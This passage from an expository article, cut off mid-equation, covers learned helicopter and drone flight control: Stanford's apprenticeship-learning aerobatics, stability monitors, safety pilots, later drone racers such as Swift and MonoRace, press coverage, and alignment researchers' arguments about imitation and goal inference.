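Used alone, either controller eventually brings any disturbance down to zero. If the computer alternates between them, however, the combined effect of two steps is

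$$D_2 D_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 100.81 & 9 \\ 9 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a disturbance grows about a hundredfold every two steps. Checking each new controller separately would not reveal the problem.

Ng and Kim's solution was a monitor that works with any learning algorithm. Whenever the algorithm proposes new gains, the monitor multiplies the tables for the last $N$ steps, including the proposed one, and calculates the most that this product could magnify a disturbance. It repeats the check assuming the new gains stay in use for two steps, three steps and so on up to $N$. If every product shrinks all disturbances by a set margin, the computer adopts the new gains. Otherwise, it keeps the old ones.

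They proved that a linear system with this monitor is stable if it starts with a stable controller. Stable here means that disturbances of limited size can never push the state beyond some fixed bound. In the alternating example, the monitor allowed a switch only about once every 140 steps, and the state stayed small.

A more realistic test used a simulated Boeing 747. The learning algorithm estimated the variance of the noise in two of the aircraft's sensors, and a standard program used the estimates to calculate the gains. Very occasionally, an estimate overshot and became negative, which a variance cannot be. The program then returned zeros for the gains, and the computer stopped using its sensors from then on. Without the monitor, the simulated aircraft went into growing oscillations that would have crashed a real one. The monitor rejected the zeros and kept the aircraft stable, even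 though it had no rule about negative variances.

The theorem promises less than it may appear to. The state stays below

$$\frac{c\,N(1+\psi)^N}{\varepsilon}$$

where $c$ is the size of the largest disturbance, $\varepsilon$ is the margin and $\psi$ limits how much one step can magnify the state. Ng and Kim used $N = 150$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the alternating example. Even if $\psi$ were only 1, the bound would be about $10^{48}$ times the largest disturbance. A helicopter could satisfy it and still hit the ground.

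The monitor also needs an accurate linear model. For some nonlinear systems, Ng and Kim proposed checking every sequence of several possible models, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with $N$. They tested the monitor on the Stanford helicopter only in simulation, using a linear approximation of its dynamics. There it steadied a learning controller that normally drove the helicopter into oscillations. In real aerobatics, the accelerations predicted by the team's general model could be off by three times the acceleration of gravity, so a monitor that relied on it might have approved a bad controller or rejected a good one. The 2010 paper does not mention the monitor.

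It makes sense to hold airliners and the Stanford helicopters to different standards because their failures carry different risks. An airliner would have passengers on board during any failure, and an airline cannot put a second pilot on the ground with a switch to take over. The Stanford team could learn from test flights because it flew unmanned models over a field with a safety pilot.

### Crashes and near misses

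The best-documented crash, which Abbeel and Ng described in 2005, involved a broken rotor head and happened while a human pilot, not a learned controller, was flying. They called it their first crash, which suggests there were others.

In 2008, Oremus reported in a newspaper on a near miss during a demonstration, when shifting clouds caused a tracking camera to lose sight of the helicopter. The computer beeped, the researchers took back control, and the helicopter landed safely. They then waited for the sky to clear.

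During aerobatics, cameras supplied the helicopter's position. Once the computer lost the camera data, it had to rely on its other sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these measurements accumulate quickly. If the computer's estimate of the helicopter's lean is off by 3 degrees, its estimate of sideways acceleration is off by about 0.5 metres per second squared. The estimated position is then wrong by 1 metre after two seconds and about 6 metres after five.

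The 2006 and 2010 papers mention other failures, including those of the early funnel controllers and the hand-written tic-tocs, but don't say whether each ended in a crash, a takeover by the safety pilot or just an ugly manoeuvre.

Neither paper gives the number of crashes or takeovers. Stanford University's project page lists 17 flight videos, all titled by manoeuvre, and none of the titles mentions a crash.

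Without those counts, readers can't separate the controller's reliability from the safety pilot's skill. Suppose a controller fails on 10 flights out of 100 and the pilot saves the helicopter nine times. The team loses one helicopter, but without the pilot it would have lost ten. Readers also can't tell what caused any crashes. Crashes from broken parts or from pilots gathering data would be weak evidence against the learned controllers, while a series of crashes during the first test of each new controller would make the method look much more expensive.

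Machine learning research groups seldom published records of their accidents, but flight-test organisations had reasons to. NASA published *Crash course* (Merlin, 2013), a book of lessons from accidents involving remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft.

### Could a pilot rescue a failed flip?

A safety pilot can save a helicopter only if the pilot can notice the failure, has enough altitude to recover in time, and has the skill to do so. A hover easily meets these conditions. The helicopter should be still, so any drift is visible, and the pilot only has to steady it. The camera failure was also easy to handle because the computer announced it.

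A flip is harder. The helicopter spends half of a normal flip upside down, so the pilot cannot treat an odd angle as a sign of trouble and has to judge whether the motion looks right for that moment. Suppose the controller fails to reverse the collective as the helicopter turns over. The rotor then pushes the inverted helicopter towards the ground, and if it pushes with a force equal to the helicopter's weight, the helicopter accelerates downwards at $2g$. After $t$ seconds, the pilot takes over and gets an upward thrust of twice the weight, which some small aerobatic models can produce. The height lost before the descent stops is

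$$g t^2 + 2 g t^2 = 3 g t^2$$

where the first term is the drop before the takeover and the second is the distance needed to stop.

| Time until the pilot corrects the thrust | Height lost |
|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 1.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.4 m |
| 1 s | 29 m |

Doubling the delay quadruples the height needed. The calculation leaves out air resistance, but it shows why the team needed either a quick pilot or plenty of height.

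When the pilot released the switch, the helicopter responded to the current position of the pilot's sticks. Sticks set for an upright hover would have driven the helicopter downwards during the half of the flip when it was upside down. The pilot therefore had to follow the manoeuvre closely enough to know which way up the helicopter was when releasing the switch.

A pilot who took over during an autorotation landing could do even less. The flare began 9 metres up, less than two seconds from the ground at the glide's rate of descent, and the rotor had under half its usual energy, which a pilot who took over late could not restore. The team tested the glide in separate flights, in which the controller usually kept the rotor within 30 revolutions per minute of its target. For the last few metres, though, the main evidence of safety is the 25 landings without damage.

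The Stanford pilots had the skill to rescue the helicopter, since Oku could fly flips and tic-tocs himself and knew how they should look. According to Abbeel and colleagues, only exceptional pilots can fly a tic-toc, a chaos or an autorotation landing. A team with an ordinary pilot could have used Oku's recordings to train the same controllers, but would have been much less likely to save the helicopter when a controller failed.

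## Later flying machines and robots

The Stanford pilots gathered data for the dynamics model, demonstrated the manoeuvres, provided a standard to compare the controller with, and took over when it failed. Engineers have since built machines that do without some of this help, and their results show which parts the method needed. Most of these machines are quadrotors, which are easier to model than helicopters because each propeller's lift is roughly proportional to the square of its rotation speed. At racing speeds, though, the airflow around a quadrotor is also hard to predict.

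### Half a second of memory

In 2008 the Stanford team dealt with unmeasured airflow by fitting a separate dynamics model to each moment of a manoeuvre. Those models were useless for manoeuvres that nobody had demonstrated. In *Deep Learning Helicopter Dynamics Models* (2015), Punjani and Abbeel instead trained a single neural network on the Stanford recordings to predict the helicopter's acceleration from the last half second of motion and commands. Flights with similar recent histories should have similar airflow, even during different manoeuvres.

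The network consists of rectified linear units. Each unit computes $\max(0,\, w\cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the half second of data and $w$ and $b$ are learned in training. Its output is therefore either zero or a linear function of the data. For a single number $x$, for instance, the formula $3x + 2\max(0, x-1)$ has a slope of 3 when $x$ is below 1 and 5 when it is above 1. A network with many units combines many linear models in this way, and training determines both what each one predicts and where it applies, so the engineers no longer have to label the manoeuvres or line them up in time.

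Punjani reported in *Machine Learning for Helicopter Dynamics Models* that the network cut the error in predicted acceleration by 58% compared with earlier methods, and by 60% along the up-down axis, which was the hardest to predict. The largest errors came in aggressive freestyle flying, chaos and tic-tocs, according to a poster by Punjani and Abbeel.

These tests measured how well the models predicted recorded flights, not whether they could help fly a helicopter. In *Learning Quadrotor Dynamics Using Neural Network for Flight Control*, Bansal, Akametalu and colleagues (2016) tested a learned model in control of a real quadrotor. They trained a network on flights in which the drone either moved or turned, then used it to control both at once. *SkyJEPA* (2026) used learned models to predict further ahead, for quadrotor controllers that go from the simulator to a real drone without further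 training.

The helicopter network still depended on a skilled pilot. As *Deep Learning in Robotics* (2017) notes, a human expert had flown the aerobatics in its training data.

### A teacher made of software

Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, taught a 1.15-kilogram quadrotor to fly aerobatics without recordings of a pilot. The drone learned a loop, a barrel roll and a Matty flip, which is a backward loop that begins with a half turn of the nose.

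Kaufmann and colleagues drew the target trajectories themselves. Stanford had tried this in 2006 and produced a flip that no helicopter could fly. With a quadrotor, however, once an engineer specifies a reasonably smooth path for its position and heading, the rest of its motion follows. The acceleration along the path, together with gravity, determines how hard the rotors must push and in which direction, and so how far the drone must lean. The engineer doesn't have to guess a combination of angle, thrust and speed, the step at which the hand-written tic-tocs had failed.

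At the top of a loop of radius $r$, gravity alone bends the drone's path if its speed is $\sqrt{rg}$. The rotors then produce no thrust, and the calculation cannot determine which way the drone should point, so the team required a speed at least 10% higher. For a radius of 1.5 metres, the minimum was 4.2 metres per second, and the drone flew at 4.5. At that speed, the rotors push with about 0.4 times the drone's weight at the top of the loop and 2.4 times at the bottom.

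The teacher was a controller that repeatedly optimised the next stretch of flight, using a quadratic cost with hand-chosen weights, as in LQR. It worked only in the simulator, which could supply the drone's exact position, orientation and speed. The student was a neural network that received only data from onboard motion sensors and points tracked from one camera image to the next.

The student learned by DAgger, with the teacher correcting its simulated flights. A human pilot could hardly provide such corrections, which would require naming the right stick positions many times a second while someone else flew. In the early flights, the program used the student's command only if it was close to the teacher's, and it relaxed this limit after every 30 flights. It also replaced some commands with random ones so that the student would encounter a wider range of states. Training took 150 simulated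 flights.

The real drone then completed each of the three manoeuvres ten times out of ten. A flight counted as a success only if the drone flew the manoeuvre correctly without the safety pilot intervening, so the paper includes a count of takeovers, which the Stanford papers do not. Thirty flights are still a small sample. A controller that failed on one flight in ten would complete 30 in a row about 4% of the time.

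Kaufmann and colleagues gave three reasons for not using human demonstrations. Expert pilots are expensive, training in simulation cannot damage the drone, and the software teacher can demonstrate manoeuvres that only the best pilots can fly. By their account, earlier aerobatic work, including Stanford's, had also assumed near-perfect knowledge of the aircraft's state, which usually requires sensors around the flying field. Their student needed only onboard sensors. In simulation, it strayed from the loop by an average of 24 centimetres, compared with 43 centimetres for a conventional controller that estimated its position from the same sensors.

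### Racing for progress

The drone racer Swift had neither a teacher nor a target trajectory. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained its controller in simulation on a reward that they wrote by hand:

$$r_t = \lambda_1\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + r_t^{\text{view}} + r_t^{\text{smooth}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance to the next gate. The other terms favour keeping that gate in the camera's view and giving smooth commands, and they subtract 5 points for a crash, which also ends the simulated flight.

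Apart from the discount, the first term has the potential-based form, which avoids rewarding the drone for going in circles, as the bicycle did. Each simulated flight lasts at most 1,500 steps, so a faster drone passes more gates and receives more reward.

Swift's reward does not specify which path to take between the gates. In simulation, the team compared Swift with a method that computes the fastest path in advance and then tracks it, much as the Stanford helicopters tracked their target trajectories. That method had the best lap time with perfect sensors and simplified aerodynamics, but it could not finish a lap once the team added realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors. A target trajectory is a good way to specify a loop, because the goal is to fly that particular shape. In a race, it commits the drone to a planned path even though, after a small error, that path may no longer be the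 best one or even possible.

The researchers based the dynamics model on the physics of a quadrotor and fitted the aerodynamic terms to flight data. A controller trained in this simulator then flew the quadrotor on the real track for about 50 seconds while cameras around the room measured its exact motion. The researchers added the differences between the predicted and measured motion to the simulator and trained the controller further. This is close to Abbeel and Ng's loop of test flights and refitting, except that a learned controller rather than a pilot made the first flights on the track.

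Fast computing made the search practical. One workstation simulated 100 drones in parallel and finished the main training's 100 million steps in 50 minutes. That many steps would fill 67,000 full-length simulated flights.

Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
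| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

If Swift and the champions were evenly matched, Swift would still win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five, so the results are better evidence that it flew at their level than that it was superior. Its speed is less open to doubt, since it set the fastest race time by half a second and only two of its ten losses came from being slower. Four of the others came from hitting a gate and four from colliding with the opponent.

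Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, and its motion sensors measured acceleration that the pilots could not feel. But its camera took only 30 images a second, compared with 120 for theirs. The pilots could also slow down when they were comfortably ahead, or fly on after a crash. Swift had no information about its opponent's position and took the same risks whether it was winning or losing.

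### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) points out that Swift's races took place in a controlled setting. In the Abu Dhabi races of April 2025, the organisers supplied the drones, laid out the track and prohibited external tracking. Each drone had one forward-facing camera. A team from Delft University of Technology won both the main time trial for autonomous drones and a knockout tournament against human pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's system.

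The Delft team also used reinforcement learning in simulation and a hand-written reward, but it handled errors in the model differently, by training each controller on many simulated drones with randomly varied thrust, drag and motor response. For most controllers, these varied by 40% or more. Bagnell and Schneider had used many plausible helicopter models in their search for a controller in 2001 for the same reason. On the Delft drone's fastest lap, it stayed stable even though the measured forces sometimes fell outside the range the model gives when its parameters vary by up to 30% in either direction.

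The team trained a range of controllers during the competition and named each one after its best time. The fastest, M16, finished the two laps in 16 to 17 seconds. The most reliable, M23, took about seven seconds longer and completed 38 of its 43 flights. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the five failures to development work or hardware.

They also compared these flights with 100 simulated ones for each controller. The simulator predicted finishing times well but crashes less well, because it did not accurately model the errors in the position estimates from the camera.

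The Delft drone was again fast but fragile in the knockout rounds. It finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither human opponent recorded a finishing time. It won the final, although neither side recorded a finishing time. The losing finalist had won his semi-final in 20.74 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster when it completed the course. In a separate race with four autonomous drones flying at once, it came third because it had no means of avoiding the others.

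Another team at the event used separate modules for planning and control. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports a top speed of 43.2 kilometres per hour in the time trial, while the Delft drone reached 100 kilometres per hour on the competition track. The two systems also estimated their positions differently, so the difference in speed does not by itself show whether reinforcement learning works better than planning. The sport has progressed quickly. According to Bahnam and colleagues, the top speed in the first autonomous drone race, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second, or about 2 kilometres per hour.

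### When crashes are not acceptable

A racing team can accept five failed flights out of 43, but a helicopter carrying passengers must be far more reliable. Helder's 2020 master's thesis at Delft, *Reinforcement Learning for Helicopter Flight Control*, applied reinforcement learning to the Bo-105, a full-size helicopter, but only in simulation. Helder wrote that developing a complete adaptive controller for a real helicopter was beyond the scope of a thesis.

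Helder wanted a controller that could adapt in flight, for example after an engine failure. Pilots have only seconds to begin an autorotation, and an autopilot typically switches off and returns control to them when it can't handle a situation. Helder considered this a weak safeguard because people are bad at monitoring automation. Monitoring was easier for the safety pilot at Stanford, since test flights were short and the pilot expected trouble.

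His method estimated a simple local model during flight and adjusted the controller to follow set pitch angles and heights, without demonstrations or a model prepared in advance. The same approach had worked on a simulated business jet, which is naturally stable and stays roughly on course while the controller is learning. Helicopters lack this stability, and a simpler version of the method could not follow both the pitch and height targets in the full simulation.

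Human demonstrations can help with this early stage. In *Human demonstrations for fast and safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Schonebaum, Junell and van Kampen (2017) simulated a simplified quadrotor that had to drop a hanging load onto a target. The learning algorithm had no model of the drone. When it began with recordings of a person doing the task, it crashed less often while learning than when it started from scratch. The benefit was larger in tasks where the person's understanding led to useful states that random exploration would be slow to find.

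Abbeel and Ng argued in 2005 that a human teacher can steer a learning machine away from danger. Their argument applies when crashes during learning cause damage. Kaufmann, Bahnam and their colleagues had little need for such a teacher because they let their controllers crash in simulators, where crashes do no damage.

### A judge in place of a pilot

Racing teams can write their goal as a formula, but aerobatics is harder to score because a good loop should also look smooth and well timed. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) brought a person back into the process, this time as a judge. The judge, who needed no flying skill, watched pairs of simulated flight clips, each a little over a second long, and chose the better one.

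Five small neural networks learned to predict the judge's choices by giving every moment of flight a score. If the scores for two clips have averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the networks' disagreement gives them uncertainties $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first clip is

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. A lead of one point with an uncertainty of one point on each side gives a 76% chance. With uncertainties of a tenth of a point, the same lead makes the choice practically certain. The controller then trained on the learned scores, with a bonus for visiting states where the five networks disagreed. An exploration bonus of this kind would be reckless on a real helicopter, but here all the exploring took place in the simulator.

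Merk and colleagues first tested how well the method recovers a known goal by using an artificial judge that always preferred the clip with the higher hand-written reward. The resulting controller earned 88% as much reward as one trained directly on that reward, compared with 55% for an earlier preference method. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the runs varied widely.

A human judge then made 1,000 usable comparisons. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The controller flew a real 220-gram drone through repeated loops with no further training. The team also taught the drone to fly a vertical figure of eight using only human comparisons, without writing a reward function for it.

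The hand-written reward for the loop favoured movement around a circle and penalised jerky commands and leaving the circle's plane. The person who wrote it also judged the pairs. Excluding ties, the reward matched those judgements on only 60.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Merk and colleagues concluded that the formula misses what an observer values. That is probably right, but the figure may exaggerate the problem. The program selected many pairs because its five networks disagreed on them, and these are likely to be close calls. The team also did not test the judge's consistency by showing the same pair twice. The results do not show that the formula produces worse flying, since the controller trained on it also flew the loops and the team did not report which controller's flights the judge preferred. The judge misses things too, because a video does not show how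 much energy a manoeuvre uses or how hard it works the motors.

Researchers have used similar comparisons on robot arms and on a four-legged robot, to make its movements more expressive, though Merk and colleagues note that most work of this kind has been done only in simulation.

### Why pilots stopped demonstrating

Swift, the Delft racer and the two aerobatic quadrotors all learned to fly without a pilot's demonstrations. One explanation is that simulators improved. Another is that researchers turned to tasks that are easy to score, such as racing.

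| System | Source of the dynamics model | What specified the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford airshows | Pilot's flights | Pilot's attempts, advice and hand-set weights |
| *Deep Drone Acrobatics* | Physics simulator | Drawn paths and hand-set weights |
| Swift | Physics, corrected with flights by a learned controller | Hand-written reward for progress |
| *MonoRace* | Simulator with randomised physics | Hand-written racing reward |
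| Merk and colleagues | Physics, corrected with flight data | A person's choices between clips |

The main evidence for the importance of simulators comes from *Deep Drone Acrobatics*. Time doesn't measure how well a drone performs a Matty flip, so if easy scoring fully explained why later teams could do without a pilot, this team should still have needed one. It used a drawn path, a simulator and a software teacher instead. Swift also supports the case for simulators, because controllers trained without its corrections to the simulator could not complete a lap under realistic conditions.

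But a simulator only predicts what the drone will do, not what it should do. At Stanford, demonstrations became essential when the engineers could not write down what the helicopter should do. They wrote the targets for hovering and funnels by hand and got good results, but they needed Oku's demonstrations for the tic-toc. Even there, part of the difficulty was finding a path that the helicopter could fly, a problem that the geometry of quadrotors now largely solves.

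The two explanations therefore account for different parts of the pilot's job. Better simulators replaced the pilot as a source of flight data and made it safe to learn by crashing. Racing teams need no person to show them the goal because races are easy to score, and competitions add to the effect by attracting researchers to timed tasks. In Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a Czech team describes reaching the last ten of an American contest that drew thousands of teams, all with the same drone and a single camera.

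The change of aircraft is another reason for caution. None of these studies repeated the Stanford helicopter aerobatics with a modern simulator and no pilot, and Punjani and Abbeel's network was least accurate in the manoeuvres that would matter most. Even with a perfect simulator, researchers would still have to decide what counts as flying well in a manoeuvre like chaos, which should look irregular, though a person shown two clips could probably pick the more chaotic one.

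## How the press, reference works and alignment researchers used the results

In 2008, many reporters wrote that the Stanford helicopters had taught themselves to fly, a phrase from the university's press release of 1 September, *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly*. Headlines that repeated it included Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*, New Atlas' *Robotic helicopter teaches itself how to fly aerobatics* and AVweb's *Autonomous Helicopters Teach Themselves Aerobatics*. Some years later, researchers studying how to control much more capable machines became interested in the theory behind the flights because it offered a way to give a machine a goal that nobody can write down.

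### What "teaches itself" left out

Live Science wrongly reported that the helicopter learned "just by watching other helicopters", and that it did so instead of using software to control its flight. Oku flew the team's own helicopter, which carried sensors, and the computer received his commands along with measurements of the aircraft's motion. Cameras on the ground followed the helicopter only to measure its position. In the autonomous flights, software computed every command.

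According to AVweb, the computer sent new directions 20 times a second "with no human input". That is a fair description of the commands themselves, provided the safety pilot kept holding the switch. It doesn't describe the preparation, which Abbeel and colleagues set out in 2010:

| Part of the work | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Flying about ten attempts at a manoeuvre | Oku |
| Choosing about five of them | The researchers |
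| Advice, such as "stay in one place" | Oku and the researchers |
| Deciding what kinds of error a pilot makes | The researchers |
| Working out the intended path and its timing | The computer |
| Choosing the reward function | The researchers |
| Computing the commands | The computer, with a standard extension of LQR |
| Judging whether a flight was good enough | The researchers |

Most of what the reporters wrote was already public, because Coates and colleagues had presented their paper in Helsinki that July. Some of the coverage got the method wrong. *Self Learning Helicopters*, in The Future of Things, explained that the system averages out the differences between runs, but Coates and colleagues warn that a simple average breaks the laws of the helicopter's motion. The New Atlas article was more accurate than its headline, reporting that hand-written code had managed only novice-level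 flips and rolls and that the algorithm looked for the path the pilot was trying to fly.

Eric Feron, from the earlier MIT project, was more careful, telling reporters that "in a way, the machine teaches itself" by watching an expert. The computer did find the path of the airshow, which nobody had written down. But a reader of the headlines would probably imagine a machine that practises alone until it succeeds. That description is closer to Swift, the 2023 drone racer, which learned in a simulator without demonstrations.

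### Credit for the pilots

The press named Oku, the pilot, more often than the headlines might suggest. Live Science and a wire story by UPI (2008) named him, and Discover mentioned the pilot in its headline, *Helicopters Learn to Fly Themselves by Studying an Expert Pilot*. New Atlas named five researchers but no pilot, and AVweb named only Ng.

The pilots received different credit in the scientific papers. The 2004 paper on inverted hovering has eight authors, including Mark Diel and Ben Tse, according to Stanford University's project page. Oku received thanks in the 2008 and 2010 papers for piloting and building the helicopters, but he is not an author of either. This isn't necessarily unfair, since Diel and Tse may have done research as well as flying. But it is odd given the method, because of the three pilots, only Oku made flights that supplied the target trajectories.

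Tse's role is the least well documented in public sources. He was the team's pilot for most of 2006, according to the dates on the project page, so the recording used to guide the reward weights that year was probably his, though the paper mentions only "a pilot".

### Was it reinforcement learning?

Reference works on machine learning present the automated design of helicopter controllers as a major success of reinforcement learning. They are right if the term is defined broadly, as a computer searching for the behaviour with the highest score. The hovering controllers of 2001 to 2004 also fit a narrower definition, because the computer tried many controllers in a simulator and kept the ones that scored well.

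The aerobatic controllers fit the narrower definition poorly. Abbeel and colleagues wrote "reinforcement learning (optimal control)" in 2006, treating the two as the same thing. Their algorithm extends LQR, which control engineers had used for decades. Data from test flights improved the dynamics model, and the computer then solved the control problem again, so the score the helicopter earned in the air never adjusted the controller directly.

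Reference works also credit apprenticeship learning with sparing engineers laborious hand-tuning. This is fair for the airshows, where many reward functions worked, but misleading for the 2006 flips, because the engineers chose those reward weights by hand.

### Christiano's argument from imitation

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, wrote a series of posts on what he called AI control. He wanted methods that would keep a system acting as intended no matter how capable it became. Christiano (2016) argued in *How common is imitation?* that imitation was already "a dominant training paradigm", since object recognition systems copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators.

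In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compared a proposal of his own with Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm and found the correspondence "essentially perfect". He gave the parts names. Hugh is the expert, Eva is the program that finds reward weights, and Arthur is the reinforcement learning algorithm. With two steps from a companion post, *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, the argument runs as follows:

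1. The reward function that Eva computes in each round is really a classifier, which separates Hugh from every controller Arthur has found so far.
2. Arthur then looks for a controller that the classifier labels as Hugh, so the two programs are playing a game against each other.
3. The game ends when Eva can no longer tell them apart. Arthur's controller then performs no better than Hugh and shares all of Hugh's habits that the features can measure.
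4. A machine that imitates a person is unlikely to pursue a goal hostile to that person.
5. The machine need not stop at human ability, because Hugh can demonstrate with the help of AI assistants trained in the same way.

Christiano concluded that the technique is "a plausible ingredient in scalable AI control".

The hovering example used earlier for the 2004 algorithm shows why "classifier" is a good name. The pilot is on station 80% of the time and the poor starting controller 20%, so Eva's first rule amounts to "anyone on station more than half the time is the pilot". The tight controller is on station 90% of the time, so it passes this test more easily than the pilot. Arthur overshoots the pilot's 80%, and Eva needs another round to notice that the tight controller is too rough with the sticks.

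The claim that the machine never outperforms the expert is true of the random mixture of controllers that matches the expert on average, but not always of a single controller, which Abbeel and Ng also let an engineer pick from the collection. If position were all that mattered, for example, the tight controller would score 0.9 and the pilot 0.8, so an engineer who knew this could pick the tight controller and outperform the pilot.

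The flights also don't test the claim directly, because the Stanford team never flew the output of the unmodified 2004 algorithm as a final controller. The airshows used another method, which estimated what Oku intended instead of matching what he did, and Oku said the helicopter flew better than his demonstrations.

Christiano's companion post describes this difference as one between "liberal" apprentices, which try to uncover and pursue the expert's actual goals, and "conservative" ones, which try to do at least as well as the expert by every standard in a large class. Meeting all those standards forces a conservative apprentice to imitate the expert closely. Christiano worked with the conservative version because he didn't trust inferred goals as a way to judge behaviour very different from the expert's.

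The path the algorithm inferred stayed close to Oku's recorded flights and corrected only small errors, such as a few metres of drift or an uneven loop. In the chaos manoeuvre, the helicopter did something Oku had not demonstrated, but the engineers specified that part of the goal themselves by setting a rate of spin. The flights are therefore good evidence that inferring a goal can remove an expert's small errors, but they don't show how a system would behave far from the demonstrations, which was Christiano's worry.

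### When the machine cannot copy the expert

Christiano pointed out that Abbeel and Ng assume the machine can optimise any weighted sum of the features as well as the human can. He illustrated what happens otherwise with a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the machine cannot learn to do. A second program, which tries to tell the human from the machine, may settle on the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". The machine then trains to collect stars, fails, and ends up with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by ignoring them.

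The weights that the Stanford team found "often unsafe to fly" in 2006 may have had a problem similar to this failure, in that weights that distinguish the expert from the machine well are a poor goal for the machine to pursue. This is a guess, because the Stanford papers don't describe the unsafe weights.

*Against mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts, has a starker example. A person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, but the pile collapses in the other 5% of trials. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The robot matches the person 5% of the time if it always knocks the blocks over, and never if it always stacks them slowly.

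A judge shown one trial, equally likely to come from the person or the robot, would always tell the slow stacker from the person. With the robot that always fails, the judge would be right 97.5% of the time. By both measures, constant failure is the best imitation, though anyone would prefer slow success, which the person never demonstrated.

In the autorotation landing, for example, the helicopter needed a slower approach than any Oku had flown, so the engineers slowed down his best recording.

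Christiano called such an adjustment "meeting halfway". His reason for it, given in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, was that practical AI systems are likely to be very powerful in some respects and weaker than people in others. In his version, the expert inspects the classifier to see which habits give the human away, then drops them. In the game, the player would stop collecting stars. The Stanford engineers instead changed the recording after the flight, which they could do because they knew exactly which sensor was weak. Nobody has such exact knowledge of every ability of a large AI system.

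Imitation is appealing for safety because a machine that copies a person "never does anything you wouldn't do", in Christiano's words. He conceded in the same post that an inexact copy loses this guarantee, because it has to do something else wherever it fails to match the person. Even exact copying can be unsafe, since a perfect copy of the helicopter flight in which a pilot broke the rotor head would also have crashed.

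Christiano suggested leaving real-time tasks aside at first, since an expert has little time to consult an AI assistant during one. Oku had an onboard circuit that held the rate of turn he asked for and another that kept the engine speed steady, so the recordings showed a pilot and two simple machines working together. These devices reduced his workload but did not improve his judgement of how to fly, whereas Christiano's proposal depends on assistants that improve the expert's judgement.

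### Demonstrations as a substitute for exploring

Christiano also wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others. They listed research problems that could cause accidents in machine learning systems, including safe exploration. They suggested that expert demonstrations might remove the need to explore, or provide a baseline controller that any further exploration could stay close to.

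Demonstrations did not end the need for trials in the helicopter work, since the funnels took two rounds of test flights and refitting. But the Stanford team did avoid deliberate exploration by a learned controller. García and Fernández later showed in the simulated hovering task that small changes to a safe baseline could more than halve the penalty without a crash.

Amodei and colleagues also used a robot helicopter as an example of a hard-coded safeguard. If the helicopter came too close to the ground, the safeguard would override the learned controller and speed up the propellers to climb. The researchers warned that this works only if the designers can foresee every danger. During aerobatics, for example, the thrust that lifts an upright helicopter would drive an inverted one into the ground, so the rule would first have to check which way up the aircraft was.

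### When the expert knows it is teaching

The 2004 algorithm assumes the expert simply does the task well. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan asked what changes if the expert knows that a machine is learning. They described a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows what the reward is.

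In one of the researchers' examples, a human makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes many more. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51.

| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
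| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Making two staples is the better choice for someone working alone, but a robot watching would infer a strong preference that the human doesn't have. Making one of each is worth 0.02 less and gives the robot a much better idea of what to do. An expert who wants to teach should therefore sometimes perform the task slightly less well than they could.

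When the Stanford pilots swept the sticks back and forth, they flew poorly but produced very good data about the helicopter's dynamics, though not about the goal. When they demonstrated a manoeuvre, the algorithm treated each demonstration as an attempt to fly it properly. If Oku had exaggerated a loop in every demonstration to make its shape clear, the computer would have learned the exaggeration as part of the manoeuvre.

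### Goals and errors

To do better than its teacher, a machine has to separate the teacher's goals from the teacher's mistakes. Christiano notes in his companion post that the liberal version needs a model of the expert's constraints and cognitive limits. He developed the objection in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, arguing that even if researchers knew what a person would do in every possible situation, they could not improve on the person without deciding which parts of the behaviour were errors.

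Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into actions. Many pairs produce the same behaviour. Oku's drift, for instance, fits a pilot who wanted that drift and flew perfectly, one who wanted nothing and moved the sticks by reflex, or one who wanted the opposite and got everything backwards. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because these odd pairs are about as simple as any other.

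The same ambiguity appears in the Stanford equations. Ignoring noise and timing, the recorded position in attempt $k$ is

$$y^k = z + \delta^k$$

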